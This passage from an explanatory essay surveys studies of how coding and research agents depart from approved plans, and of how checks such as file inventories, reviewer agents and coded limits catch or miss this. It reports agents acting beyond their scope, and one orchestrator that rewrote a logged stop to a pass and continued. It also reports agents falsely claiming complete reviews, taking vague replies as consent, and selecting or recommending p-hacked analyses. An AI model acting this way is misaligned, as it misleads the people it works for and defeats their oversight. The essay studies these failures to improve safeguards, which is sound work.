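The pilot that produced the earlier figures for GLM-4.6 (0.0% with an explicit statement of scope, 17.1% without) also tested two other models in Claude Code. On the same 76 scenarios, removing the scope statement raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

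This probably overstates the benefit of a scope statement. The researchers had selected scenarios in which the statement was likely to matter, and when they repeated the test without it, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 6.6%, compared with 21.1% the first time. In a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied the wording, the files and other details, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

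The harness made a larger difference. The table shows how often each combination acted outside the request in the larger set.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands tends to stop and ask before continuing. Its completion rate was no lower than the other agents', but the comparison excludes its runs that timed out. The researchers switched off the permission checks, so the figures for Claude Code don't apply to its default mode.

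*SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. Its scenarios were designed to draw out this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for agents, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) used scripts to check whether 6,541 changes made by agents in 268 real repositories followed those instructions. Agents complied more often than not overall, but for most individual instructions they either complied consistently or essentially never did. If the same pattern holds for plans, a developer who sees an agent ignore a rule once should expect it to happen again, and repeating the rule in the next plan may not help.

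Numerical limits can fail in the same way. Abdo and Brom cite Dhruv and colleagues' study of scientific software, in which some agents worked in loops whose limits appeared only in the prompt. One loop ran for 67 rounds, although its limit was 30.

### Why agents depart

A long run can weaken the plan's influence. The plan is near the beginning of the text the model reads, and every file, error message and test result adds more text after it. Liu and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation, and the benefit of their reminders supports it. In the ANCHOR study, a model attributed 38.2% of 20,726 failures to constraints the agent hadn't noticed and another 21.9% to constraints it had treated as less important. These attributions are guesses from the record of the run, and an agent can miss a constraint in a short run too.

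Training also gives models habits that conflict with the plan. When Liu and colleagues gave Devstral-small a plan that put the patch before the reproduction test, it kept writing the test first. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly asked models to improve code that was already clean, and every model kept editing for several turns. An agent with that habit could easily go beyond a plan that calls for one small change.

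Some departures from an approved plan begin with a vague step. If the plan only says "add session expiry", an agent that measures the time from login hasn't broken it, even if the reviewer meant something else. Subtracting the other categories leaves about 13% of the ANCHOR failures labelled as misunderstandings. The share may well be higher for approved plans, because the benchmark's constraints had to be specific enough to check.

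The agent may also discover that the plan is wrong. Suppose the web application checks for new messages every minute, even when nobody is at the keyboard. The approved plan renews the session on every request, so with these checks no open session would ever expire. Neither the developer nor the agent knew about the checks when the plan was written. These studies can't show how often this happens. Liu and colleagues' generic plan, for example, contains no claims about the code that could turn out to be false.

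The harness can also cause departures from the approved plan. It may cut off earlier text to make room, or give the model conflicting instructions. Abdo and Brom also cite Wang's classification of six ways a harness can carry out something other than what a person approved. In those cases, the model may have requested the right action.

### Which departures are improvements?

If an agent notices the automatic message checks, it could renew the session only when the user does something. That departs from the plan's wording but achieves its purpose, which is to end the session after 30 idle minutes. Another agent might leave out renewal to simplify the code, and active users would lose their forms again.

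A compliance score can't distinguish these two runs. Both could score a perfect 1 under Liu and colleagues' measures, since each agent can read the code, write a test, patch and validate. A stricter check of individual steps, like the one Oota and colleagues used, would fail both because neither renewed the session on every request. Telling them apart requires knowing why the step was in the plan and what the agent found.

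Departing from the plan sometimes helped in the experiments. With no plan, the four models together solved 96 problems that they hadn't solved with the standard plan. Much of this was luck, since only 31 remained after the researchers excluded problems whose results varied between runs. In the cases they examined, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep changing the patch to pass it. Skipping the test let the agent fix the bug, although it may also have remembered the answer from training.

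Following instructions too closely can do harm. Abdo and Brom describe 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex CLI in projects with an outdated instruction file. When nothing corrected the agents, they followed the file rather than the existing code in 90.1% of their choices. Approval doesn't guarantee that a plan should be followed exactly, since the professionals who reviewed an analysis plan missed 61% of its planted faults. The faults a reviewer misses matter more when the agent follows the plan closely.

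For this reason, Liu and colleagues recommend checking runs with low compliance scores, but not treating compliance as a target to maximise. Agents trained to raise their scores might write pointless tests to complete a phase, or renew the session on every automatic check because that step was in the plan.

But a good result doesn't always justify departing from the plan. Reading files in a different order is a matter of method, and few developers would want to be asked about it. Changing what counts as user activity alters a requirement, so the agent should ask first or, if the change is easy to undo, at least report it prominently. Rewriting the message system so that it checks less often may also improve the application, but the developer approved only a change to sessions and may have colleagues who depend on the old behaviour.

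The order of steps can matter for the same reason. A plan might have the agent back up the session records before clearing them, in case something goes wrong. An agent that clears them first has departed from the plan without justification, even if nothing does go wrong.

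## Who notices when the work departs from the plan?

When an agent departs from the plan without mentioning it, the user usually has to notice. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done or reported. Only 9.33% of these episodes reached a visible resolution in the conversation. In 91.49% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

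The figure for self-correction is probably too low, because the study counted only problems that developers raised. If an agent forgets to send users with expired sessions to the login page, notices, and adds the step before reporting back, the developer has no problem to raise. But a developer who doesn't watch the run depends heavily on the agent's report to know what to look for.

### What agents report about their own work

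Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents admit that a job is unfinished. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and planted one to four defects in each set of files. They compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had read. Their standard was lenient: they counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

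In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, although each model could have processed all the files at once. In 52.8% of the reports on these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59.0% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest, at 96.2%.

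Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users, unlike those who were told the review was complete, knew that somebody still had to look at the remaining files.

The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore don't apply to every job an agent does. Still, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found a similar problem in ordinary work. They compared 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, with the records of what the agents did. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim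 was false or unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so this is not the share of work that failed.

An agent's report can be misleading even when the agent really did the work. In one session, an agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted to update hadn't changed. Anthropic advises asking for the test output, but in this case that would have shown that the tests passed without revealing the mistake.

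In nearly 300 cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the error, resolving it took a median of three more turns from the user and about six minutes of agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases ran much longer. These figures don't include the time users spent reading, or finding the error.

A second model can find many of these claims if it has the full record of the run. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims, it found about 60% of those the researchers had identified. With a procedure based on common types of misstatement, it found 87%, and about 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same team designed the procedure and decided which claims were unfaithful, so the procedure might do less well on someone else's examples.

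### A file inventory after every block of tasks

The workflow that Abdo and Brom built for Claude Code checks the files as well as the agent's account of them. Most of it runs through a main agent, which they call the orchestrator:

1. The main agent writes a decision record, a spec, a plan and a task list, and the user must approve each document before work on the next one begins.
2. A reviewer agent compares each document with a fixed list of defects.
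3. The main agent hands each task to a new executor agent, which may change only the files listed in that task.
4. After each block of tasks, the main agent takes an inventory of the project folder, with the path, size and modification time of every file. It compares this with the inventory from the start of the round. If a file has changed and no completed task declared it, the work should stop.

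In the session task, the list might allow changes to the session settings and the tests. The inventory would then show an undeclared change if the executor also rewrote the login page. It wouldn't reveal that the executor had mistakenly started the 30-minute clock at login, because that error would be in a file the executor was allowed to edit. The check also misses changes outside the folder, such as deleted records in a live database.

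Abdo and Brom studied nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects. These included a Fortran solver, several Python programs, two technical books and the paper about the workflow itself. Nearly all the recorded model responses came from Claude Opus 5, which now has a successor. The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks. All but two of the unfinished tasks belonged to the two book revisions, one of which was interrupted while the other was still under way.

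The main agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, and four of those checks stopped the work.

| Origin of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | Checks that stopped the work |
|---|---|---|
| File-syncing software | 6 | 3 |
| The authors' requests or authorisations during the run | 3 | 0 |
| A verification command that rebuilt files its task didn't list | 1 | 0 |
| An executor that ran a syntax check on its own initiative | 1 | 1 |

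Three of the four stops were for changes by the syncing software, which had created a temporary file, altered the dates of two scripts and restored an old version of another file. The executor caused only the other stop, when its syntax check left some temporary files behind. A user who gets mostly false alarms may start approving them without checking, much as people do with permission prompts. After the first stop in the project that produced the paper, the authors told the agent to continue without asking at each step.

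The people departed from the plan too. They asked for changes while the agents were working, and the workflow had no procedure for this, so the inventory couldn't be used to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones. They also edited one of the books themselves during a run, although its spec allowed changes only through tasks. Abdo and Brom suggest, but haven't tested, adding a task for each such request. The user would approve the task, and the check would then include it in the expected work.

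The 11 flags undercount the undeclared changes. The main agent recorded others as acceptable, and at least three times it took a new starting inventory that already included changes made outside any task. In one of the book projects, it logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the log, but the main agent continued anyway and checked the next block four minutes later. An agent that runs the check, records the result and decides whether to stop is largely supervising itself.

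Even an accurate record is no use if nobody acts on it. In the same book project, the executor noted in four separate tasks that a chapter's text never referred to two of its figures. The main agent copied each note into the log, but nobody acted on the notes before the authors noticed the problem while reading the chapter.

The study is better evidence of how these controls fail than of how well they work. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and examined their own projects. With no control group, they can't tell whether the file lists kept the executor within scope or it would have stayed there anyway. The agent also kept the logs, and Claude Code did the analysis under their direction. Nobody can rerun the individual checks, because the agent saved inventories only for whole rounds.

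### What the reviewer agent found

The reviewer can find problems before the executor touches any files. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first review found at least one "blocking" defect in 15 of 20 documents, including all four specs and all four task lists. The main agent must fix blocking defects before handing the document to the user. The table lists the ones the reviewer cited most often in those documents, counting repeat reviews.

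| Document | Defect | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Spec | A technical claim without a confirmed source | 15 |
| Spec | A subjective acceptance criterion | 11 |
| Spec | A decision from the decision record that the spec doesn't cover | 8 |
| Spec | A decision that the spec makes on its own | 6 |
| Task list | A verification step that nobody can run as written | 9 |
| Task list | A task that leaves a decision to the executor | 5 |
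| Task list | An empty field or placeholder | 3 |

A person skimming for the general idea could easily miss most of these faults. "Sessions expire after a reasonable time" reads well enough, but no test can show whether the application meets it. The list helps less when a requirement is precise but wrong, since "sessions expire 30 minutes after login" is testable even if it is the wrong rule.

Nobody checked how many of the findings were real defects. The reviewer had instructions to expect no defects most of the time, but only five of its 111 reports found none. The drafts may have had that many defects, or the reviewer may have over-reported, which Anthropic warns is a tendency of reviewers asked to find gaps. The reviewer also wasn't always independent. In 39 of the 81 recorded review requests, the main agent added its own comments, such as a claim that it had already fixed earlier findings.

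The workflow calls for one review per document, but the main agent often requested more. Thirty of these extra reviews followed a report with no blocking defects, and six of those 30 found blocking defects. The documents had changed in between, so the revisions may have introduced the defects, or the earlier review may have missed them.

### When a vague reply becomes consent

In the book project where the main agent tried to rewrite its verdict, it also changed the approved plan after misreading a reply:

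1. It asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones.
2. The authors answered with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc.", which didn't clearly choose either option.
3. The main agent took this as consent to the replacement and added four tasks to the approved list.
4. The reviewer warned that the new tasks had no approval and that one would force the executor to make a choice of its own.
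5. The main agent edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes, without another review or a question to the authors.
6. After the replacement, the authors objected and ordered the agent to reverse it.

The reviewer noticed the problem in time but could not stop the work. It had classed the finding as "serious", one level below "blocking", and the workflow required the main agent to pass such findings on to the user. The inventory didn't help either, because it flagged only the reversal in this project, presumably because the unapproved tasks had declared their files and the reversal belonged to no task. The check compared the work with the current task list, which was no longer the one the authors had approved.

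*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a similar misreading. An agent recommended a tool to the head of a research project, who replied "continué", which this person usually used to mean "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began immediately, although an oversight agent had told it to stand down.

Some agents treat a question as permission to change files. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. The agent still created, edited or deleted files in 6 of the 100 sessions with GPT-5.6 Terra, 15 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 31 with Kimi K3. Some of these edits affected only comments or documents. In others, the agent changed the program itself,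 and one agent, asked how feasible something would be, replied that it had already built it. A developer who asks "why does the clock start at login?" may only want to know the reason, but Tang and colleagues also saw agents treat questions as permission in real sessions.

One remedy is for the software to require explicit consent. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which a program shows the user the exact action and waits for the word CONFIRM. Any other reply continues the conversation. Each confirmation covers one execution of the action exactly as shown, and answering a question doesn't authorise anything. Suppose the agent in the session task asks when the clock should start and whether it may clear the existing sessions, and the developer types "from the last request, go ahead". That reply settles when the clock starts, but under this rule the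 agent would still need a separate confirmation before clearing the sessions, which would log everyone out.

Requiring this for every small edit would bring back the stream of prompts that people approve without reading. It makes more sense for actions that are hard to undo and for changes to the approved plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly recommends that boundaries stay in place when an agent changes its plan. The four figure tasks would then have needed their own approval. Even a clear approval isn't a complete safeguard, because a harness can execute something different from what the user approved.

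### Rules in the prompt and limits in code

Nearly all the controls in Abdo and Brom's workflow are instructions. The model often follows them, but nothing prevents it from continuing, as it did after logging the stop. If a limit is in code, the harness blocks the action even when the model attempts it. The reviewer agent had one such limit, because Claude Code gave it only tools for reading.

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of limiting AI agents as they translated a particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. An author agent wrote the code and a reviewer agent checked it, for up to five cycles. In eight runs, the researchers' own harness, CodeScribe, enforced limits on how many times an agent could call the model and which commands it could run. In three runs on Claude Code, similar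 limits were only written in the agents' instructions.

The author agents on Claude Code had a written limit and often exceeded it, as in the case already mentioned that used 67 model calls instead of 30. In CodeScribe, where a program does the counting, no phase went over the limit, as expected. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were few runs and the two harnesses also used different base agents.

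The coded limits didn't noticeably reduce the amount of finished work. With Opus 5, the agents completed 12 to 15 files per run in CodeScribe, and 13 and 15 in the two comparable runs on Claude Code. Sonnet 5 completed only three files per run in CodeScribe, where it spent much of its effort retrying failed commands, including some that the harness had blocked. It also completed three on Claude Code, so the limits may not explain its low output.

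An unenforced limit can also be wrong without anyone noticing. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that 65 of the 69 agent loops in one software catalogue had a limit of 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. Real agents took a median of 48 seconds for a single turn, so 60 seconds was far too short for ten attempts. The developers discovered this only after they fixed a fault that had stopped the software from enforcing the limit. Until then, every test had passed because the tests used a demonstration program that finished an attempt in less than half a second.

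Coded limits work well for boundaries that a program can recognise, such as a folder. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets agents edit the user's project folders freely but requires permission before they write anywhere else in the home directory. Otherwise, an agent could loosen its own permissions by changing its settings file. Abdo and Brom propose moving their inventory out of the model's control in the same way. A program would compare the contents of files instead of their dates and sizes, save every inventory and impose a stop that the agent can't override. Comparing contents would remove the false alarms about altered dates, but temporary files from the syncing software would still trigger the check unless the team declared that software in advance.

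No program can enforce a decision that the spec leaves out. In the physics project, one Fortran file defined four levels of numerical precision, and the spec didn't explain how to represent them in C++. In some runs the agent created proper number types, while in others it wrote plain integers that only labelled the levels. Both versions passed every test because the translated code never used these definitions. The agent noticed the gap and referred the file to a person in only one run, the first on Claude Code.

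## What changes when the agent is doing research?

In software, a person can often judge a result without knowing how the agent reached it. If a request after 31 minutes leads to the login page, that part of the expiry works, even if the agent tried 19 other versions first. But the strength of a statistical finding as evidence depends on what else the researcher tried and when they settled on the method. In research, a reviewer can therefore also compare a plan fixed in advance with the finished report, to see whether the researcher chose the hypothesis, the metric, the exclusions or the stopping point after seeing the results.

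### Twenty comparisons

Suppose the company tries the 30-minute expiry on a random half of its users for a month, then asks an agent whether the expiry changed what users do. The agent can check 20 measures, including logins, purchases and support requests. Suppose also that the expiry has no effect on any of them.

For each measure, the agent calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real effect. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the 20 comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

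1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The agent might then report that "users with the new expiry made more purchases (p = 0.03)". This is accurate, and anyone who reruns the code on the same data will get the same number. But with 20 comparisons and no real effects, the smallest p-value will be 0.03 or lower about 46% of the time. A reviewer who knows about all 20 can allow for them, for example by requiring a p-value of 0.0025 or lower (0.05 divided by 20), which reduces the overall chance of a false positive to about 5%. However, the final report might not mention the other 19. If an earlier plan had named logins as the main measure, the reviewer could easily see that the agent had switched to purchases.

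The 64% is only a rough guide to real data. Measures from the same users tend to overlap, which lowers the real figure, but an agent can also try different subgroups, exclusions and time periods, which raises it.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a dataset on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, a link between more education and fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). It did say that it had searched all the pairs. Even with 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the lowest p-value would be 0.019 or less about 32% of the time.

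### What fixed plans have done for human researchers

Scientists can guard against this by preregistering a study, which means filing the plan in a public archive before they see the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before any results exist.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

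The whole difference can't be attributed to the fixed plan. A journal that has already agreed to publish a study will print negative results that might otherwise never appear, so the gap could come from less selective publication, fewer false positives or both. Scheel and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't separate the two effects. Researchers also choose whether to use the format. If they use it more often to repeat earlier studies or to test ideas they doubt, fewer hypotheses will succeed regardless of how they conduct the research.

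Preregistration seems to make less difference when no journal has committed in advance to publishing the results. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered, and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. One possible reason is that nobody has to read a preregistered plan.

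Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, did read the plans. They collected the studies that had earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017, and compared 27 of them with the published articles. Two had no departures from the plan and one disclosed all of its departures. The other 24 had at least one that the article did not fully disclose. Most departures concerned three parts of the plan:

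| Part of the plan | No departure | All departures disclosed | At least one undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion of data | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Some departures were trivial, such as a study that recruited 81 children instead of 80 and disclosed it. Others had ordinary explanations, including requests from the journal's reviewers. Claesen and colleagues did not measure how much the departures affected the findings, and they don't treat them as evidence of misconduct. The sample was small and dated from when preregistration was new in psychology. But a later count had a similar result. Only 15 of 92 preregistered studies that led to papers fully followed their plans, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*.

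Vague plans caused problems here, as they do in software. Claesen and colleagues couldn't use 11 of the 38 plans they started with. They couldn't reliably find or identify the final version of four, and the other seven lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis. When a plan was merely unspecific, they gave the study the benefit of the doubt, so studies with vaguer plans were less likely to be counted as deviating from them.

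### Do agents select what they report?

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested this by simulating a trial of an employment programme in which every effect was zero. The trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each recorded after 6 and 12 months. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, which participants to include and the details of the statistical model.

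When asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", four frontier agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. A single test chosen in advance would produce a false positive about 5% of the time. Testing 18 independent outcomes would produce at least one in about 60% of trials, so an agent could reach Opus 5.5's rate just by testing every outcome and reporting the best. The higher rates probably also required trying subgroups or different statistical models.

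The prompt invited this behaviour, and a narrower question should produce less of it. Results on real data were mixed. When the models were asked for the most statistically compelling result from a well-known economics dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the results were favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently used the same analysis. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

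So a reviewer can't rely on the agent's own description of how carefully it searched. Some agents adjusted their p-values for multiple comparisons, but they chose which comparisons to count only after looking at the data, so the adjustment didn't solve the problem.

A person who has seen a result can't forget it, but a fresh copy of an agent can start again with no memory of the first run. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct a p-value after the work is finished:

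1. They draw random subsamples of the data and run the agent's reported analysis on each one.
2. They separate the subsamples in which the p-value is at least as low as the reported one from the rest.
3. They give each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, and record whether it chooses the same analysis.
4. They compare how often it does so in the favourable subsamples (*a*) and in the others (*b*).

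For a reported p-value *p*, the corrected value is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of favourable and other subsamples in which the agent's copies choose the same analysis. If the two shares are equal, the value stays the same. Suppose the agent reported p = 0.03 for purchases, and its copies choose purchases in 60% of the favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. The corrected value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant. In the simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%.

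Rerunning the agent lets a reviewer estimate how much the choice of analysis depended on the results, which after-the-fact review can't do with human researchers. But it takes many runs; in the tests based on real studies, each correction used 240. It also assumes that the data didn't influence the person who wrote the prompt. If the developer reads the first answer and asks the agent to try something else, the developer is also choosing an analysis based on the results, and rerunning the agent can't correct for that. Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the whole analysis in the prompt would avoid the problem, but this would give up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

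People do put this kind of pressure on agents. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps with A/B tests, which, like the expiry trial, compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. Some users asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect, or whether there was a valid reason to remove a date that kept the result from being significant. In several sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking (adjusting the analysis until the result is significant), for example by dropping unfavourable days. The team now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments that somebody extended after seeing the results. The audit has to cover the conversation because the final chart won't show which dates the user asked about.

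### Two research projects by agents

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to find the truth from the willingness to base conclusions only on the evidence. An agent can honestly report everything it tried and still do poor research, which is roughly what happened in the most detailed test so far.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented processors for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

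The goal of the "Personas" project was to find out whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The goal of the "TabPFN" project was to find a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

The agents did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments, repairing faulty computing environments and producing complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Nobody had to approve a plan in these runs, so the last column of the table is inferred from the reviews and the logs.

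| Fault | Project | Where a reviewer could first have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picked five traits by hand, with no principle behind the choice | Personas | The plan, if it lists the traits |
| It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | Personas | The plan, if it defines the measure |
| The training texts were few and mostly written by the agent or a model | Personas | The plan, if it gives their source and size |
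| The agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5 | Personas | The log, next to the plan |
| Nearly all the tests used artificial changes to the data | TabPFN | The plan, if it names the test data |
| After a few signals inside the model failed, the agent concluded that none could work | TabPFN | The draft's conclusion, next to its experiments |
| The detector it recommended closely resembled earlier work | TabPFN | The change of direction, for a reader who knows the field |
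| The paper exceeded the page limit | Both | The finished paper |

Four of the eight faults could have shown up in a specific plan, which is a good reason to review one. A circular measure is much easier to replace before the agent has run hundreds of experiments with it. But the reader would have needed the right knowledge to notice the faults. The Personas reviewer objected to the traits partly because psychologists already have established sets, which most people approving the plan wouldn't know. The professionals in the Copilot exercise missed most of the planted faults, even though that plan was much closer to their daily work.

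The plan for the 42-hour exploration would have passed any review because it was sensible, but the agent then ignored it. To catch this, someone would have had to check on the run after five hours, when 115 hours remained before the original deadline.

The reviewer of the Personas paper also wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices made after the results were known. A reader of the finished paper can suspect this, but needs a dated plan or the run's logs to tell which choices those were.

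Reviewing the result did find many of the same faults. Each agent could send its draft to a reviewer agent, which also called the traits "hand-picked" in its last report on the Personas paper. The reviewer agents never recommended acceptance, and the research agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better study. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they had money to start again. A human reviewer who saw the same draft could have insisted on a new design.

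Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing. The agents started with appealing claims and dropped them when tests didn't support them. A difference in tasks may explain why Gunsilius and colleagues found high rates of false positives on simulated data. They asked for one compelling finding from a dataset with many possible comparisons, while the agents in the Kirgis study knew that reviewers would examine their methods. An audit for deception could also miss the selection of a favourable analysis, since that doesn't require hiding anything.

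The study covered only two projects, and its reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders were already known for the view that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence any time soon. A repeat of the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex had many of the same problems, although that agent registered its hypotheses in advance and found a real dataset with the right kind of change.

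### Letting researchers choose the direction

Some research systems give people a say in the plan. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), a mathematician states what they want to prove and receives several proposed strategies. They can edit, merge or discard these before choosing one to develop. The mathematician and the agents then work from a shared proof outline that both can change. People choose the strategy because the designers think this choice depends most on mathematical taste.

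*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace from Google in which mathematicians direct agents through open-ended research. The system helps users refine their requests and tracks failed hypotheses. Its developers report that it helped researchers solve open problems in early tests, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much the human direction contributed.

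In mathematics, choosing a strategy mostly saves effort. A correct proof is still correct after 19 failed attempts, so a reviewer doesn't need to know about them. In experiments, a record of failed hypotheses would do more than save effort, because it would show the reviewer how many comparisons the agent had tried. The documents that users approve in Abdo and Brom's workflow could hold this record, but somebody would also need to check it against the log of what the agent ran.

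### When the plan has to change

Exploratory research can't simply follow a fixed plan, because its purpose is to find out what is worth testing. A researcher may discover that an instrument is broken, that a statistical model doesn't suit the data, or that an unexpected pattern is more interesting than the original question. Claesen and colleagues argue that keeping to a plan with a methodological flaw would be bad statistical judgment, and that following a plan rigidly can hold back discovery.

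The agents in the two projects needed to change course more. The one on TabPFN rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one, although about 110 hours remained. A plan that committed it to a single hypothesis would have made this worse, but it might have helped to require the agent to test three methods properly before choosing one, and to stop and ask a person for advice if all three failed. For exploratory work, it makes more sense for a plan to specify how the agent will search and when it must ask for advice than what it should find.

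The agent can then change the plan through dated amendments. Each one should state what changed, why, and which results the agent had already seen. Two amendments in the expiry trial might read:

- **3 March.** Exclude mobile users on 2 March, when an outage stopped them from logging in. No comparison between the groups run yet.
- **12 March.** Change the main measure from logins to purchases, which showed the largest difference. All 20 comparisons already run.

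Few reviewers would worry about the first, because the reason for it is unrelated to the outcome and the outage affected both groups. The second is also legitimate, but it makes the purchase result a lead to follow up rather than a finding. The harness should add the dates and keep the log of what the agent has run, since an agent that writes its own record can omit things or change them later.

Claesen and colleagues also suggest reporting the planned analysis next to the revised one. If excluding the mobile users makes no difference, the reader need not worry about it. If the effect appears only after the exclusion, the reader should look harder at the reason for excluding them.

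The company needs a separate confirmatory run to find out whether the purchase result is real. The agent writes down one hypothesis, one measure, the exclusions and the sample size, and a person approves them. The agent then runs that analysis once on data not used in the search, such as a new month with new users. If the expiry has no effect, the first search has a 64% chance of producing a false lead, and that lead has a 5% chance of passing the new test, so the chance of both is about 3%.

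The company could instead set aside the data from half of the original users before the agent starts. This avoids a month's wait but makes real effects easier to miss. A test that has an 80% chance of detecting an effect with all the data has only about a 51% chance with half of it. The harness should keep the reserved half where the agent can't read it, because an instruction not to look is easy to break.

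The confirmatory run has to be recorded even if it finds nothing. Otherwise the agent could test its second-best lead on the same reserved data, then its third, and report only the one that passed.

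## When is each kind of review worth its cost?

Reviewing a plan takes time on every task, but it saves time only when the plan is wrong and the reviewer notices. Whether it pays on average depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the plan is wrong;
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer notices the error;
- *L*, the human time lost if the error surfaces only at the end;
- *a*, the human time needed to review the plan.

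Plan review pays when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *a*.

The illustrations below use invented figures. In all three, the review takes 8 minutes and the plan has a 20% chance of being wrong.

| Illustration | *d* | *L* | Average time saved | Does an 8-minute review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Large change, careful reader | 0.5 | 120 minutes | 12 minutes | Yes |
| B. Small change, careful reader | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | No |
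| C. Large change, careless reader | 0.15 | 120 minutes | 3.6 minutes | No |

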